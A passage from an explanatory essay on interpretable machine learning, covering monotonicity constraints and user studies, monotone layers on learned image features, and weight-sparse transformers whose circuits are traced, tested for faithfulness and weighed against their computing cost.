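Both kinds of list were shown in the same way and had nearly the same accuracy and length, so the constraint itself probably explains the preference. The first neurologist had worked on the project for a year and knew that it aimed for comprehensible rules, but the second did not know its goals. A rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still low. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, put online in 2018, reports the same preference on two medical datasets, again with no loss of accuracy.

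However, none of the three tests measures willingness to follow a rule. A neurologist may prefer a monotone list because it agrees with medical training, without being any better at predicting its output or noticing when it is wrong. No study appears to have compared monotone and unconstrained models on any of these tests with both presented in the same way.

### An experiment that would

A two-by-two design could separate the effect of the function class from the effect of how the model is shown. Half the participants would get a monotone additive model and know that it was monotone, and the other half would get an unconstrained additive model. Within each half, some would see a list of feature attributions for each case, and the others would see the full component curves.

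| | Attributions for each case | Component curves |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | Neither the direction nor the size of a change | Both, though the curves may have many turns |
| Monotone model | The direction of a change | Both, from curves without turns |

The cells show what a careful reader could work out about the effect of raising one input. If people reason this way, the constraint should help most with questions about direction, and mainly for people who see attributions, since curves already show the direction. For questions about size, whether people see attributions or curves should matter much more than the constraint. Curves without turns might still take less effort to read, as the ratings collected by Kruschel and colleagues suggest.

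The two models would need to be equally accurate, or people might just respond to the more accurate one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method that could supply such a pair. It approximates the set of additive models that predict almost equally well, then searches that set for one with a requested shape. In its example, a diabetes model has a jump in its curve for blood pressure, and the search finds a version whose curve only falls. The experimenters could then choose test cases for which both models give the same prediction, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their apartments.

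Each participant would predict the model's output for new cases, make decisions with its help, and look for mistakes, with a separate score for each. Predicting the model's output first may influence the later answers, so different participants should do the tasks in different orders.

An extra group could see curves that are monotone in the wrong direction, such as a risk of default that falls with every missed payment. These curves are as simple in shape as the correct ones but contradict what people expect. If people used them just as easily, the benefit of monotonicity would come from the simple shape; otherwise, at least part of it would come from agreement with what people already believe.

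The planted mistakes should include some that the constraint would hide. If the model were constrained so that predicted income never falls with age, the spike at 38 would become a less conspicuous step, but the faulty records would still be in the data. People with the monotone model might then predict its output better but find fewer of its defects. The experiment would also have to be large. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used roughly 150 to 250 people per group, and detecting that a constraint helps more under one view than another requires about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

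## Can constraints make image and language models readable?

A lender knows that another missed payment should not make an applicant look safer, but there is no general rule for whether brightening a particular pixel should make a photograph look more or less like a cat. The same pixel might show a white ear in one photograph and a dark sofa in the next.

Requiring a digit classifier's scores to move in only one direction as ink is added would distort them. Adding ink to a handwritten 3 can turn it into an 8, so if extra ink could never lower the score for "this is a 3", the 8 would have to score at least as high as the 3 inside it. If extra ink could never raise the score instead, a blank image would score at least as high as any 3.

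Language models have a similar problem. They turn each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers whose roles are learned in training. In a simple network, rotating all the vectors and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate would leave the outputs unchanged, but a constraint on the 17th number would then apply to something different.

Monotonicity still makes sense for any named inputs that accompany an image. Liu and colleagues trained a network to detect chest disease from an X-ray and four facts about the patient. They required the predicted risk never to fall as age or the number of follow-up examinations increased, and left the image unconstrained. A doctor knows which way age can change the prediction for a given X-ray, but learns nothing about how the network uses the X-ray.

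### Monotone layers on learned features

The usual workaround is to split the network in two:

f(x) = g(h(x)).

The early layers, h, are unconstrained and turn the image into a short list of features. The later layers, g, must be monotone in those features. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) builds g from layers with positive weights, and training determines whether each feature raises or lowers the output.

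Requiring the output to be monotone in a network's learned features does not reduce expressive power, because the last layer of an ordinary network is usually a weighted sum, which is already monotone in the features it receives. This is good for accuracy, but it also means the constraint excludes hardly any function from images to outputs. Monotonicity in a credit model limits how the score can respond to a borrower's actual debts, whereas here it limits only how the output responds to features the network learned.

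Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested MonoNet on five tabular datasets, using three learned features. It was more accurate than both a decision tree and a points-based scoring system on three of the datasets. To find out what a feature represents, they sort the training cases by its value and look at both ends of the list. In a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, one feature has women who never married at the top and married men at the bottom, and higher values lower the predicted chance of earning that much. The direction of the effect is certain, but the extremes don't show whether the feature tracks sex, marriage or something related to both, or what it represents in the middle of its range.

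Their image example is a single handwritten 5 that the network misclassified as a 3. They start from a hidden feature that raises the score for 3, find a filter (a small pattern detector) that raises this feature, and look at where in the image the filter responded. The chain is easy to follow because the direction of each effect is known. However, they warn that editing that part of the image would have unpredictable results, because the output is not monotone in the pixels. An edit usually changes several features at once, so the score can move the wrong way without breaking the constraint, as it did for the lender with two copies of one column.

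Liu and colleagues used a similar design to tell pairs of digits apart. Their image layers feed just two neurons. The first can only raise the probability of one digit and lower that of the other, and the second does the reverse. They then erased the 5% of pixels with the largest effect on the first neuron. In the monotone network this made a 2 look like a 7, while in an unconstrained network it hardly changed the digit's appearance.

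These pictures cover one image from each of three pairs, so they are only illustrations. The comparison also favours the monotone network, because nothing in the unconstrained one ties the first neuron to a particular digit. The measured accuracy was almost the same for both networks on ordinary images, and higher for the monotone one when an attacker made small changes to the pixels. That is useful, but a network can resist attacks without being readable.

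Even a convincing picture may not settle what a feature responds to. A feature that raises the score for "cow" might respond to grass. Its effect on the score would still be in the right direction, and every photograph of a cow in a field would seem to confirm the mistaken view that it detects cows.

### Fewer numbers, still without names

*MonoCon* attaches a small monotone network to a pretrained image or sentence model and trains the two together, so that items with the same label get similar lists of numbers. The added network's weights are all non-negative, so it cannot subtract one feature from another. The hypothesis was that this would force the model to drop conflicting features.

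The lists became much more compact. The table shows how many independent directions are needed to capture 99% of their variation. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly from their five nearest neighbours.

| Data | Model | Directions needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of image | No added network | 125 | 77.8% |
| 100 kinds of image | Unconstrained added network | 78 | 78.3% |
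| 100 kinds of image | Monotone added network | 14 | 77.0% |
| 10 kinds of image | No added network | 21 | 94.4% |
| 10 kinds of image | Monotone added network | 7 | 94.5% |

The second row matters most because it shows that adding a network explains only part of the reduction. On a sentence task, the monotone version needed 86 directions instead of 292, and its score fell only from 81.8 to 81.3. These measurements seem to come from single training runs.

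The claim that the features are "disentangled" is based on pictures of their correlations, which show clear blocks of features that rise and fall together. Nobody checked whether a block corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as fur or wheels. Fourteen unnamed numbers are easier to store than 125, but a reader still has to work out what they mean.

### Features that are monotone in the pixels

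Krasnov and colleagues make the features monotone in the raw inputs. They avoid the problem of the 3 and the 8 because the features are not scores for a digit. A separate step, which need not be monotone, classifies each image by the ten labelled images with the most similar features.

Two pixels can illustrate the theorem that a monotone network needs at most twice as many features as an unconstrained one. The feature "left pixel minus right pixel" is not monotone, because it falls as the right pixel brightens. But it equals 2 × left minus (left + right), and neither 2 × left nor left + right falls when either pixel brightens.

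Adding a large enough multiple of total brightness makes any smooth feature increase with every pixel. All the features can share the same brightness term, so one extra output is enough in principle. Since almost any feature can be made monotonic this way, requiring monotonicity in the pixels barely limits what a model can represent, but a reader also learns little about a feature from knowing that it is monotonic. The theorem shows only that suitable features exist, so training may not find them.

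The tests mostly fit the theorem. On handwritten digits and measurements of dried beans, an ordinary Kolmogorov–Arnold network was more accurate than a monotone one with the same number of features, but less accurate than a monotone one with twice as many. On telescope data, the monotone network did better even with the same number of features. On pictures of clothing, the largest monotone network needed a finer spline grid to beat an ordinary one with half as many features.

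A second test used artificial images of a bright spot, generated from three known factors: its width, height and brightness. Raising any factor brightened pixels or left them unchanged, so the data fit the constraint exactly. The monotone network scored 72.6 on a measure of how well each learned feature captured a single factor, while the ordinary network scored 10.1. However, the monotone network's reconstructions of the images had about twice the error. This is the best evidence that monotonicity can help a network find meaningful features, but it comes from images whose factors were all known and all had monotone effects. For real images, the paper's only evidence is example pictures, such as a 3 that gradually becomes a 9 as one feature rises.

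### Removing most of the connections

Sparsity, unlike monotonicity, doesn't require anyone to know whether an input should raise or lower the output. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, the algorithm keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

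To measure readability, they wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit. They froze as many components as they could at their average values without the loss exceeding 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining components. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

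A circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made that mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is much stronger evidence of understanding than a clear diagram of the circuit.

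This kind of sparsity restricts the connections in a network, and leaves the shape of its input-output function open. For example, the function

ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1)

needs only four weights and a bias, but it rises until x = 1 and then falls. Conversely, a monotone network can have no zero weights at all. Nor does a weight-sparse model necessarily use few inputs, as a sparse model of medical records does. A reader who knows only that most weights are zero can't rule out any particular behaviour. The benefit is a diagram small enough to follow.

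### Does the circuit describe the model?

The constraint is part of the model's design, but a circuit found afterwards is a post hoc explanation and can be wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits and then tested whether they matched the models they came from.

One test searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit with about 30 components and over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule. A circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten components.

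Another task was completing sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences whose two names differed in gender, so "match the first name's gender" and "choose the opposite of the second name's gender" worked equally well. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits the search found were almost always wrong. Those circuits implemented the second rule, while the model must have been using something closer to the first.

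Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication also replaced frozen components with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because a prediction based on it held for the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change, and use a language model to write a short rule describing those places. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically.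 The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Training text | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | Varied text | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because those models share an architecture and training text. Sparse training clearly helps, although at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, such as at the words "import" and "from", and not what it contributes there.

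### Can these restrictions scale?

Monotone layers require little enough computing to add to almost any network, but they leave the early layers unrestricted, and in a large model those layers do most of the computation. Weight sparsity constrains nearly the whole model, but Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one of similar ability. At that rate, if a dense model cost $10 million to train, a sparse model of similar ability would cost at least $1 billion.

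Better software could reduce the gap but probably not close it. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On one widely used chip, such multiplication runs about 16 times as fast as other operations. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. By comparison, GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

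The case for continuing is that making a sparse model wider, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, improves both its predictions and its readability. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, and to look for the same mechanisms in stronger dense models. The dense models that shared the bracket mistake give some support to this second hope. But even if all goes well, Gao and colleagues expect explanations of complex behaviour to be enormous, and they accept that some abilities may have no simple description.

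Meanwhile, ordinary models have become easier to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to translate neuron activity into cleaner features, because researchers had often assumed that single neurons were too muddled to interpret. The finding is compatible with the low scores for dense models in the table, since a neuron can have a clear role even if none of its individual weights does. Such circuits still need the kind of checks that Drori applied.

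Post hoc study is therefore currently the only practical way to interpret the language models people use. Gao seems to agree. He writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train new models is a drawback of the method, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

Sparse models might still help with that study. Gao and colleagues trained one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building a sparse copy of one narrow but important behaviour,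 such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than copying everything a frontier model does. So far, they have tried the bridges only on a four-layer model and these two coding tasks.
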